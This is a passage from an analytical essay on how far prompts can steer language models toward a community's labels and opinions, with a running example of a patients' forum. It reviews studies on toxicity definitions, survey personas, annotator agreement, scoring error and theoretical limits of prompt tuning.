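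Rescuing errors is also easy if new errors don't matter. Telling a model to reverse its usual answers, for example, would rescue every error but spoil every correct answer. A narrow definition of hate speech led Mistral Small to correct 73.7% of its errors and spoil 21.0% of its correct answers. Because it had several correct answers for every error, the new errors cancelled out the whole gain. The invented forum's net gain of 60 decisions could consist of 60 corrections and no new errors, a rescue rate of 21%, or of 100 corrections and 40 new errors, a rate of 34%. It is harder to correct a model's answers on some posts without changing its answers on similar ones. The concept view has more force here, because a model can do that only if it can tell the two kinds of post apart.

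Some of the errors must also be mistakes in the labels. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 20 posts wrong and the community would relabel 8 of them on a second look. A prompt that corrected every real error would have a rescue rate of 12 in 20, or 60%, and a higher rate would mean the model had started to copy labeling mistakes. Compared with 60%, a rate of 34.8% looks less like a failure. Faulty labels could also partly explain why confident errors are hard to correct, because a model that confidently disagrees with a label will sometimes be right. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce annotators' bias about identity groups, and the rates ran from 24.9% to 38.2%. This makes that bias an unlikely explanation, but the result is only weak evidence about careless labeling.

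The pattern was much weaker outside toxicity. On two other tasks, spotting irony and telling opinions from facts, the nine models averaged 65.1% with the bare prompt, 68.5% with a definition and 78.8% with four examples. Casanova and colleagues stress that the examples corrected only 45.0% of the errors, but a gain of nearly 14 points from four examples is hard to reconcile with a general limit on what prompts can do.

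The nine models are also old. The newest came out in January 2025, and none of them reasons at length before answering. All had also been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Casanova and colleagues point out that developers may have deliberately made models hard to steer on toxicity, which would explain some of the resistance to prompting. They would need to compare models before and after that training to find out.

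### Measuring how close a model's concept is

Testing this view requires measuring a model's concept separately from its mistakes. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to describe in its own words what counts as toxic. They then used sentence encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to calculate how close each description was to the dataset's definition. The average closeness over six encoders is the model's definition-specific familiarity (DSF) with that dataset.

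Across 54 pairs of model and dataset, including a sixth dataset added for this analysis, DSF had a correlation of +0.74 with accuracy. Much of that arises because some datasets are harder than others. With differences between datasets removed, the partial correlation was +0.41 (p = 0.003). Each model's ability to reproduce the datasets' text from memory had a partial correlation of −0.19 with accuracy. So the models that scored better tended to be those with the closer concept, rather than those that remembered more of the test material.

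A partial correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation that remains once the dataset is known, so most of the difference between models has other sources. The correlation also depended on the prompt, rising to 0.62 with four examples and no definition and falling to 0.25 with the definition, a value that could be chance (p = 0.085). We would expect this drop if the definition supplied some of what the models lacked, so it counts against the stronger versions of the view. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that raising a model's DSF raises its accuracy.

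DSF could still be useful to a community that has a choice of models, because measuring it takes only a handful of prompts and no labelled data. The patients' forum could prompt several models to define medical advice, compare the definitions with its own rules, and start with the model whose definition is closest.

### Models do follow unusual definitions

Changing the definition in a prompt considerably changes a model's judgments, so training does not completely fix the model's concept. When Casanova and colleagues supplied narrow definitions, which count only attacks on identity groups, the models flagged too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad definitions, they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on which borrowed definition the prompt contained. The models' average confidence stayed between 85%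 and 91% throughout, so a community cannot use it to tell that a definition is wrong.

One borrowed definition, from the Fox News dataset, scored slightly higher (82.6%) than the datasets' own definitions (82.0%). Casanova and colleagues suggest that this definition may be closer to the models' own concept. But the 82.6% figure leaves out the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest, so the comparison favors the borrowed definition.

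Newer models also respond to definitions. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. As a control, they reworded a definition without changing its rules. Swapping definitions changed the labels on 2.9% to 61.0% of texts, depending on the concept and model, while rewording changed 1.4% to 22.2%. For each concept and model, swapping changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as rewording. The 61.0% figure, for Sonnet on fake news, is unreliable because the texts were single sentences that lacked the facts some of the definitions require.

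Hate speech, the concept nearest to a forum's concerns, was the least sensitive of the six. This could be because the model's concept of it is fixed, but it could also be because most of the texts would be harmless under any definition. Mamaev and colleagues drew them at random from a collection in which only about 8% of comments are toxic. Their experiment also measures whether labels change, not whether the new labels are correct.

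A category's name may affect a model more than its definition does. Mamaev and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues (2026), who shuffled the names in a set of categories so that each had the wrong definition. Every method they tested then scored below 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests a simple experiment for the patients' forum, which could replace the category name "medical advice" with a made-up name with no associations.

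### Asking a model to answer as a group

Opinion surveys offer another test, because pollsters have already recorded how each group answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, along with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. It tests nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, first without naming a group and then naming one in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat.

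When the questions didn't name a group, most models' opinions were about as far from the US public's as Democrats' are from Republicans' on climate change. Naming a group moved most models closer to it, but only modestly, and the models still represented some groups badly, such as people over 65. Santurkar and colleagues also found that one of the newest models tended to give only a group's dominant opinion, and its answers showed more than 99% approval for Joe Biden.

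Meister and colleagues compared a persona (an instruction to answer as a member of the group) with a persona plus the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. Adding the real answers helped every model except GPT-3.5 and reduced stereotyping. When asked how likely a Democrat was to read a particular book, models with only a persona gave "very unlikely" a 13% chance on average, whereas 33% of actual Democrats chose it. If five answers can correct much of the caricature, the persona prompt lacked information, and the model's concept of a Democrat was not fixed. Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the groups' answers. Their average distance from the truth was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4, so the best model was slightly better than people at describing a group from the outside.

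### Demographic prompts since 2025

Later studies mostly agree that naming a group does little by itself. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin asked fifteen models 92 questions from three surveys. For the five main models, adding a demographic group to the prompt raised the average alignment score from 80.1% to 81.1% when the models wrote out percentages. When the researchers sampled single answers, the score stayed at 64.0%.

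The same researchers then corrected the model's output instead of changing the prompt. They fitted a regression on human answers to some of the questions to convert the model's percentages into more realistic ones, then applied it to the remaining questions. This raised alignment by 16.3% on average, and one to ten examples were enough to be useful. A community could do this with a frozen model, although it is no longer prompting. The corrected scores were at most about a point higher when the prompt had named the group. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from making the answers less extreme for everybody, and little from information about particular groups.

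Small models show the same inconsistency. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compares answers from Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B with US answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Personas built from several attributes gave no consistent gain, and sometimes made the match worse for groups with few respondents. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tests every combination of up to nine attributes on five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. It averages results over three wordings of the prompt and uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with people's ratings. For toxicity, four of the five models improved. The best was Mistral-7B, which rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and politics. For politeness, four of the five did best with no attributes, and adding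 race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks at one to three attributes and that a full profile reduces it. The reduction seems real for some models, but their method exaggerates the peak because picking the best of many noisy results inflates the score. With eight attributes, there are 56 possible sets of three but only one full profile. The same inflation can occur when GEPA picks the best of nine prompts.

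Reward models, which score replies so that developers can train language models on the scores, barely respond to demographic prompts. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on the Pew questions with the same three kinds of prompt that Santurkar and colleagues used. The effect sizes were all small (0.064, 0.086 and 0.148), and most of the models matched a group better when the prompt did not mention that group. This result matters to a community that plans to use a reward model as its judge, but it is weaker evidence about chat models, which developers train to follow instructions.

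The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They compared eight models with national answers to 144 questions from the World Values Survey, and added to the prompt in stages. Alignment in per cent for the oldest and newest OpenAI models they tested:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, China | GPT-5, China | GPT-3.5, Germany | GPT-5, Germany |
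|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, in English | 78.2 | 83.5 | 79.9 | 88.3 |
| Told to answer as a member of that country | 78.5 | 89.5 | 81.9 | 91.3 |
| Also given five real sets of answers | 81.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 89.8 |
| The same, in the country's language | 83.5 | 90.4 | 84.8 | 92.2 |

Naming China in the prompt moved GPT-3.5 by 0.3 points and GPT-5 by 6. The older studies may therefore understate the effect of a simple persona on a stronger model, at least for large countries that have been written about extensively. Translating the prompt helped in more than 82% of the 240 cases that Liu and colleagues tested, so the choice of language alone can change which opinions a model gives.

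But a model can match a country's answers to each question and still simulate people whose combinations of answers are unrealistic. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, personas often collapsed a group's answers into a single stereotypical response. A model fine-tuned on text from the groups kept more variety, though it often overstated how much the members disagree. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-6.1-Sol simulate Americans using the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those of the real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

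GPT-6.1-Sol, by far the strongest of the three models, was the most extreme on both measures. It answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, but there is no sign here that newer models give less stereotyped answers.

### What happens as the prompt gets longer

We can also look for a limit by adding to a prompt until the model's behaviour stops changing. Miehling and colleagues did this with six open models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft and 32 traits, such as agreeableness or the belief that the ends justify the means. They put one statement of a trait into the prompt, then several, and recorded the steerability index each time.

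One statement gave Llama-3-8B an average index of 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 for IBM's Granite-7B. More statements generally moved a model further, until the effect levelled off. This happened sooner and at a higher level in the more advanced models, perhaps because they needed fewer statements to infer the intended behaviour. Phi-3-medium sometimes moved back toward its default as the number of statements grew. Miehling and colleagues suspect this comes from a defence against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour.

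The two directions differ partly because the models' default behaviour leaves more room on one side than on the other. Miehling and colleagues believe that there is also real resistance, which varies by trait and keeps models within a limited region around their default. The flattening is consistent with that, but they added only one kind of statement. As with the extra sample answers in Steer-Bench, a different kind of content might still move the model.

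### The reply that these studies barely searched

Supporters of prompting can make the same objection to most of the survey evidence, because these studies tested only a few prompts. Santurkar and colleagues and Elle each tried three ways of naming a group, Meister and colleagues tried two kinds of steering, and Liu and colleagues used a few formats they had written in advance. Telling the model to reason step by step did not help in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), but that is only one more template.

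A persona's content matters as well as its wording. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), personas built from people's public behaviour in unrelated areas rarely did better than basic demographics, mainly because they described the wrong population. Assigning personas to the right groups improved alignment substantially.

A few studies did search for better prompts. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried every combination of attributes, but always in the same kind of sentence, and Casanova and colleagues used DSPy to choose examples. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a method that writes personality traits into a prompt as numbers, then adjusts them until the model's answers are as close as possible to a human distribution.

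Bang and colleagues tested 32 persona designs on half of one survey, then used the best one on two other surveys, changing only the issues it named. Their personas state how closely a person follows politics, which values matter to her, and on which issues she disagrees with her party. They also adjusted the model's output, making each simulated person answer more consistently and matching the totals to published results. When the simulated people were as consistent as real people, this design came closer to the real pattern of opinions than all six other kinds of persona, for both open models and all three surveys. The gains for GPT-6.1-Sol were only partial. Errors also remained larger than the difference between two samples of real people, at 1.68 against 1.10 in the main comparison, which used Qwen.

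So a better-designed prompt removed only part of what looked like a fixed stereotype. Neither Casanova and colleagues nor Bang and colleagues used an optimiser that rewrites instructions based on the model's mistakes. The patients' forum has used one, GEPA, and can now run several of the resulting prompts on the same development posts. If the prompts fail on different posts, further searching may help. If they all fail on the same posts, and the moderators stand by those labels, the sceptic has a better case.

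## Whether the target and its score can be trusted

The forum's 230 remaining errors may not all be errors. Each one is a post on which the model disagreed with a past moderator, but the moderator may have been hasty, or the rules may allow either decision. The score is also an estimate from a limited sample, and some scoring methods reward things the community doesn't want. A score can therefore stop rising for reasons other than the prompt or the model.

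### How often the moderators agree with each other

The invented forum asks a second moderator to decide past cases again without seeing the original outcomes, and she agrees with 88% of them. This figure, the forum's agreement limit, is a fairer yardstick for the model than 100%, and it cuts the model's gap from 23 points to 11.

The percentage of agreement means little unless we know how common each decision is. Half of the forum's cases are "keep", so random guesses would match the past decisions half the time. Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa turns the moderator's 88% into 0.76 and the model's 77% into 0.54. On a forum that removed only 5% of posts, a moderator who approved every post without reading it would agree with 95% of past decisions, but her kappa would be zero.

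### Why a model can beat the agreement limit

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest score a model could reach, but it isn't. Two moderators can disagree because either of them slipped, whereas a model that never slipped would disagree with a moderator only when the moderator did. Suppose that each moderator makes the decision the group would reach on reflection with probability p, and that their slips are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

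p² + (1 − p)² = 0.88

This gives p ≈ 0.936, so a model that always made the considered decision would match about 94% of past decisions, six points above the agreement limit. If three moderators voted on each case, that model would match the majority about 99% of the time, and a fourth moderator would match that majority about 93% of the time.

Under the same assumptions, the forum's model, which matches 77% of past decisions, would match about 81% of the considered ones, so slips account for only about four of the 23 missing points. This estimate would change if the moderators shared a mistaken habit, because that would raise their agreement with each other and hide some of the slips.

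Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, reached the same conclusion by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items with the same probabilistic rule, so they often disagreed by chance. A simple statistical model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 between the annotators themselves. The model had learned the rule without the random variation. Because the annotators used the same rule, the result also applies to one person labelling everything twice, so a single moderator's self-agreement is not a ceiling either. The model's advantage grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise between them.

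Language models have beaten people at predicting a group's view. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used Americans' ratings of how appropriate 555 everyday behaviours are, such as reading in church. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than those of any of the 555 participants, and GPT-5 beat 97.8% of them. The comparison favours the models, because they had to estimate the average while the participants gave their own ratings. GPT-4.5 also made some large mistakes. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 9, while people's average was 7.7. So a model can beat every member of a group and still make errors that a better prompt could correct.

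A model's agreement with a majority vote isn't comparable to the agreement between two people, because a majority is easier to match than a single person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56.0% of the time, while a language model agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. A fairer check removed one person at a time and measured how well that person and the model each agreed with the remaining people. The model did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of these comparisons.

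But a model can pass such checks too easily when people barely agree. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators, and recommends using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because even an uninformative model starts to pass when agreement is very low. Agreement on persuasiveness was 0.118 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, so the model's success on it may not mean much.

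Models sometimes do badly even when people agree, which suggests that the problem is in the prompt or the model. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), human coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a text described singing (a kappa of 0.92), but the models' average F1 was only 0.57. It fell to 0.31 on the two features that people agreed on least. Human agreement was a reasonable guide to which features the models would do badly on, but the models fell well short of it even on the easy ones.

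### When the rules allow more than one answer

Disagreement can also come from the wording of the target. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models label the same texts with identical instructions. On the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the researchers' agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

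People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the seven clearer studies, the models' average agreement with the third coder was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed and 0.66 where they disagreed.

Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one of the least clear tasks, identifying texts about an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Their agreement with each other rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with them at between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models from 2024 did worse with the more detailed instructions. The human gain is probably inflated, because the coders wrote the new rules themselves and applied them to texts they had already labelled. The models did not have that advantage, although the new rules may have suited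 those 100 texts unusually well.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human labels to a capable model's. That argument is weaker for a community target, because a social scientist wants a written definition applied consistently, while a forum wants its own judgement reproduced, including the parts nobody has written down. So a model's disagreement with the moderators doesn't show that the moderators are wrong about their own forum.

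Their method for finding unclear rules is still useful. The patients' forum could run its prompt on several models and have the moderators discuss the posts on which the models disagree. Where the rules do allow both answers, the moderators can amend them, which improves the prompt as well as the target. They would then have to relabel any old decisions the amendment affects, or the score would penalise the model for following the new rules.

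### The sampling error of a held-out score

The forum tested its prompt on 1,000 held-out decisions, and another 1,000 would have given a slightly different score. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n items as:

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

With s = 0.77 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.33 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 77% ± 2.6 points, or roughly 74% to 80%. The second moderator's 88% is also uncertain. If she reviewed only 200 decisions, her interval would be ± 4.5 points, and the gap between her and the model could be anywhere from a few points to nearly 20.

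The formula assumes that the items are independent, but posts from the same thread often raise the same issue, and a model that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. If the forum's 1,000 posts came from a small number of long threads, the error could be closer to ± 8 points than ± 2.6. The moderators can avoid most of this increase by sampling posts from many threads.

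Comparing two prompts on the same posts is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because posts that both prompts get right or wrong cancel out. Treating the forum's 71% and 77% as independent gives a gain of 6 points ± 3.8. If the new prompt corrected 100 decisions and made 40 new errors, comparing post by post narrows the margin of error to ± 2.3. The gain from GEPA is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. A further gain of two points would be borderline if it came from 60 corrections and 40 new errors, since its margin of error would be ± 2.0.

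A model may also answer the same post differently on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the variation between runs was usually larger, and averaging several runs reduces it. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference he could reliably detect fell from 11 points to between two and four when he paired the questions and averaged the runs. The forum could do the same by running each prompt several times on every post. It would still be limited by the number of posts, because repeated runs on the same 1,000 decisions add no information about how the model would treat others.

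### What a model states and what it answers

When the target is a distribution of answers, the score also depends on which of the model's distributions researchers use, as Meister and colleagues found with GPT-4. The stated distribution consists of the percentages a model writes when asked how a group would answer. The next-token distribution consists of the probabilities the model gives to each option letter when it has to choose one, and these determine the answers it produces.

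*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two distributions for three open models on the World Values Survey, with the models answering as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. It measures alignment as one minus the Wasserstein distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for top answers use the same kind of scale, and an exact match scores 1.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
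|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, next-token | 0.765 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Alignment, stated | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.843 |
| Top answer's closeness to people's, next-token | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.748 |
| Top answer's closeness to people's, stated | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.765 |
| Questions on which the two top answers match | 64.9% | 62.5% | 60.5% |

The most likely answer in the stated distribution differed from the most likely answer in the next-token distribution on an average of 37% of questions. A model can therefore write that most people in a country would disagree with a statement and then, when asked to answer as one of them, agree with it. The stated distribution scores better overall because of how widely it spreads the answers, but its top answers are no closer to people's. Normalised entropy measures this spread, from 0 when one option has all the probability to 1 when the options are equally likely.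 It averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for the next-token ones (in these measurements the prompt named no country).

A model can score well against a community whose answers are evenly spread just by giving flat percentages. When OLMo stated percentages without being told which country to represent, they matched Mongolia's answers better than those of any other country or region except one, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers in the survey were spread almost evenly over the options. Giving every option the same share would score 0.863 against Mongolia, and OLMo scored 0.888. Against the United States, an even spread would score 0.800 and OLMo scored 0.892. Most of the score for Mongolia thus comes from how evenly Mongolians' answers are spread. Liu and colleagues don't rule out that the model's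 opinions are close to Mongolians', but the score can't establish it. Any community that scores distributions should report the score of an even spread next to the model's.

Their proposed remedy is to mix the two distributions:

D = w × (next-token) + (1 − w) × (stated)

Suppose the next-token distribution gives "agree" 90% and the stated distribution gives it 40%. With a weight of w = 0.3 on the next-token distribution, the mixture gives "agree" 55%, so it has the same top answer as the next-token distribution but is much less extreme. A fitting procedure chooses w to keep the mixture close to the stated distribution, with a penalty whenever the mixture's top answer differs from that of the next-token distribution. The procedure uses human answers only to choose the size of the penalty.

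Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the mixture's top answer matched the top next-token answer on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the stated distribution. But its total variation distance from people's answers was 33.8%, compared with 28.8% for the stated distribution. The mixture was therefore 24 points more consistent and five points less accurate. Liu and colleagues weight a point of each equally, but someone who only wants to estimate a population's opinions has no reason to accept lower accuracy for more consistency.

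With the mixture, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth for OLMo, and by an average of 11.3 places across the six models. To test whether the new rankings were better, Liu and colleagues compared them with the models' scores on a test of everyday cultural knowledge. Alignment scores based on the mixture tracked the knowledge scores better than those based on the stated distribution in 10 of 12 comparisons, though each comparison covered only 11 countries.

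The mixture describes the model better but doesn't change its behavior. Users would still get answers drawn from the next-token distribution, or only the most likely answer if the system always picks it. A community that plans to use a model as a stand-in for its members should therefore score the answers the model gives, by asking each question many times and counting the responses. If the community only wants an estimate of its members' views, the stated percentages are the better choice.

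### How answers hang together

Scoring each question separately also misses errors in how answers relate to each other, such as the excessive correlations that Bang and colleagues found in simulated Americans. A model could match the share of people who support each of two policies but miss that supporters of one usually oppose the other.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tests for such errors with ten groups from the World Values Survey, including Germans, women and conservatives. It compares two ways of steering Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. One is a persona prompt, and the other is OpinionGPT, which adds small parts to the model for each group, trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions. Each version answered 193 questions 500 times.

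On single questions, OpinionGPT was closer than the persona prompt to people's answers for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then averaged each group's answers to each question and measured, for every pair of questions, whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. The resulting pattern correlated with the human one at 0.158 for the persona prompt and 0.090 for OpinionGPT, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999, so survey noise does not explain the low scores. When the researchers combined questions into 12 broad topics, the persona prompt's correlation rose to 0.240, while OpinionGPT's fell to −0.018.

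Even this reversal depends on which score is used. The correlation between the two patterns does not reflect how strong the relationships are. By typical error size, OpinionGPT did slightly better on individual questions (0.638 against 0.679, lower is better) and worse on topics. Neither method was close to the human pattern on either measure.

The study is limited because Phi-3 is far smaller than current models and training on Reddit posts is a weak test of what a model could learn from a group's own survey answers. The correlations come from only ten group averages. They measure whether the model places groups correctly relative to each other, not whether one simulated person's answers fit together. A community that wants to simulate individual members would need to have each simulated person answer the whole survey, then check whether the answers fit together.

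### When the input lacks the deciding information

Annotators may have used information that the model never sees. Richie and colleagues included this in their simulations by letting the annotators use a second variable and hiding it from the model. The annotators agreed with each other more than the model agreed with them in only eight of the 54 combinations of settings, and the model lacked the second variable in all eight.

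*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), a study of baseball fans, may be a real case. It used about 10,000 surveys that five Major League Baseball teams sent out after games. Fans rated their experience from 0 to 10 and explained it in writing, and GPT models predicted the rating from the text alone. All three researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose platform ran the experiment, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

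With a generic prompt, GPT-4.1 was within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time. This rose to 69% with an improved prompt, which instructed the model to give priority to any overall verdict, then weigh the good against the bad, and not to penalise minor complaints too heavily. With the same improved prompt, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 67% and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 61%. The comment's text made far more difference than the prompt or the model. GPT-4.1 with the improved prompt scored 86% on comments with only positive keywords and 44% on comments with only negative ones.

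Hong and colleagues argue that most of the remaining error can't be removed because people write about what stood out but rate the experience as a whole. One fan was thrilled that the team had won, complained at length about a vendor and gave the game an 8. The model predicted a 4. The comment doesn't show how much the vendor mattered to the fan.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hong and colleagues tried only two prompts, neither with examples, and did not ask people to guess the ratings from the same comments. The models also guessed too low on average, by 0.83 points for the best configuration. A community could partly correct this bias by adjusting the models' guesses afterwards, with no new information.

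The main score, the share of predictions within one point of the fan's own rating, also leaves little room for a prompt to show an effect. About 65% of the fans gave an 8, 9 or 10, so a program that always answered 9 would score 65%, almost as high as GPT-4.1. The average error separates the two much better, at 1.96 points for the constant answer and 1.22 for GPT-4.1 with the improved prompt. The improved prompt still helped only a little on that measure, since the average error with the generic prompt was 1.29.

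The patients' forum may have the same problem. Its moderators know which members have had warnings and which have promoted a product before, while the model sees only the post. To check, the forum can give the second moderator each post without the member's name or history. If her agreement with past decisions falls from 88% to around 77%, the model is doing about as well as she can with the same information, and the forum should try adding members' histories to the prompt. If it stays near 88%, the posts contain enough to decide most cases and the 11-point gap has some other cause.

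## Whether a prompt that reaches the target must exist

If the second moderator still matches about 88% of past decisions when she sees only the posts, then the model, which matches 77%, is missing something that a person can find in them. Whether some prompt would close that gap is partly a mathematical question, and there are proofs that seem to support both answers. Nearly all of them concern transformers, the type of neural network used in almost every current language model.

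Much of the conflict disappears once we look at which transformer each proof is about. Proving that somebody could build a transformer that the right prompt can steer to any target does not prove the same of a transformer that already exists, which is what the forum needs. The proofs also allow different kinds of prompt. A model begins by turning each token of text into a vector, a list of numbers. A text prompt can use only the vectors that belong to tokens, while a soft prompt can use any vectors. A proof that no soft prompt can do something therefore covers text prompts too, but a proof that a suitable soft prompt exists does not show that any text would work.

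### Transformers built to be prompted

For any permitted error, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer with fixed weights and proves that a soft prompt can make it approximate any function in a very large class to within that error. These functions map one sequence of vectors to another, and the main restriction is that the output cannot change faster than a set rate as the input changes.

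The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, on which only finitely many functions exist. It numbers these functions, puts the target function's number in the prompt, and constructs a network that reads the number and applies the matching function. If the input and output are each a single number rounded to one of ten values, there are 10¹⁰ functions, and ten digits are enough to pick one out. Those digits can be the function's ten outputs in order, so the prompt is in effect a lookup table. The table grows very quickly with the size of the input: for a sequence of ten vectors with two numbers each, there are 10²⁰ possible inputs with 20 output digits each, so the table needs 2 × 10²¹ digits.

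Later proofs work with simpler networks. Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied prefix-tuning, which supplies trained vectors to every layer rather than only at the input. According to Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, the proof needs only one attention head (the component that lets one token draw on others), and the number of layers need only grow in proportion to the input length. Abbasi and Hooshmand point out that the proof comes with no method for finding the prefix and no experiments.

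For smooth functions, *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a sufficient prompt length of order ε^(−p/(2β)) for an error of ε, where p is the number of input variables and β measures how smooth the function is. With β = 2, halving the error doubles this length for four variables and multiplies it by about 1,000 for forty.

Some proofs that a suitable prompt exists use impractically long prompts. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated the prompt length that a construction by Hu and colleagues (2025) would need to memorise two input–output pairs, each two tokens long. With vectors the size of those in BERT, a 2018 language model, the prompt would contain more than 10^(10^640) numbers, even with a generous allowance for error. This figure applies to Hu and colleagues' proof, not to those of Wang or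 Petrov. The proof guarantees only that this length is sufficient, so a much shorter prompt might also work.

All of these proofs depend on weights chosen for the purpose. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) stresses that training is not guaranteed to find such weights or come close to them, and studies networks with random weights instead. Those networks are not trained language models either. The forum can conclude from this work only that nothing in the transformer design itself stops a prompt from controlling what the network does. Ordinary training plausibly teaches a model to follow its context, as supporters of prompting would add, but no theorem covers this.

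### Limits that hold for a given transformer

Wang and colleagues also proved negative results for transformers whose weights are already set. The simplest concerns a one-layer network and a dataset of two examples that end in the same token. In a transformer layer, each token's vector changes by a weighted average of contributions from the other tokens, including those in the prompt. The prompt's contribution to the shared last token points in the same direction in both examples, and only its weight can differ. They choose the examples so that the last token must move in incompatible directions, so no soft prompt of any length can get both right.

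They tested this with vectors of ten numbers. Beyond a certain length, adding tokens to the soft prompt no longer reduced the error, whereas fine-tuning part of the network or applying a small LoRA update to it brought the error almost to zero. Meyer and colleagues later removed most of the assumptions and showed that for most pairs of targets a prompt cannot achieve even a near match. But the argument works only for one layer. In a deeper network, the shared token has already picked up information from the rest of its example by the second layer, so the prompt can affect it differently in each example. Wang and colleagues list extending the argument to several layers as an open problem.

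Their result for deeper networks has another weakness. They show that if no layer magnifies differences between its inputs, the network never gives exactly the same output to two different inputs, so no prompt can teach it a dataset in which two inputs share an output. Moderation is such a dataset, since hundreds of posts share the answer "remove". However, the output in the theorem is a vector, and a language model can produce many different vectors that all make "remove" the most likely next word.

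Meyer and colleagues proved a limit for transformers of any depth. It rests on the fact that prompts that are nearly the same produce outputs that are nearly the same, as long as the vectors stay within a fixed size. The proof has three steps:

1. Count how many clearly different sets of outputs are possible for a given list of inputs.
2. Divide the space of soft prompts into cells so small that all the prompts in a cell give almost the same outputs, and count the cells.
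3. Compare the counts. If there are more sets of outputs than cells, some of them are beyond the reach of any prompt of that length.

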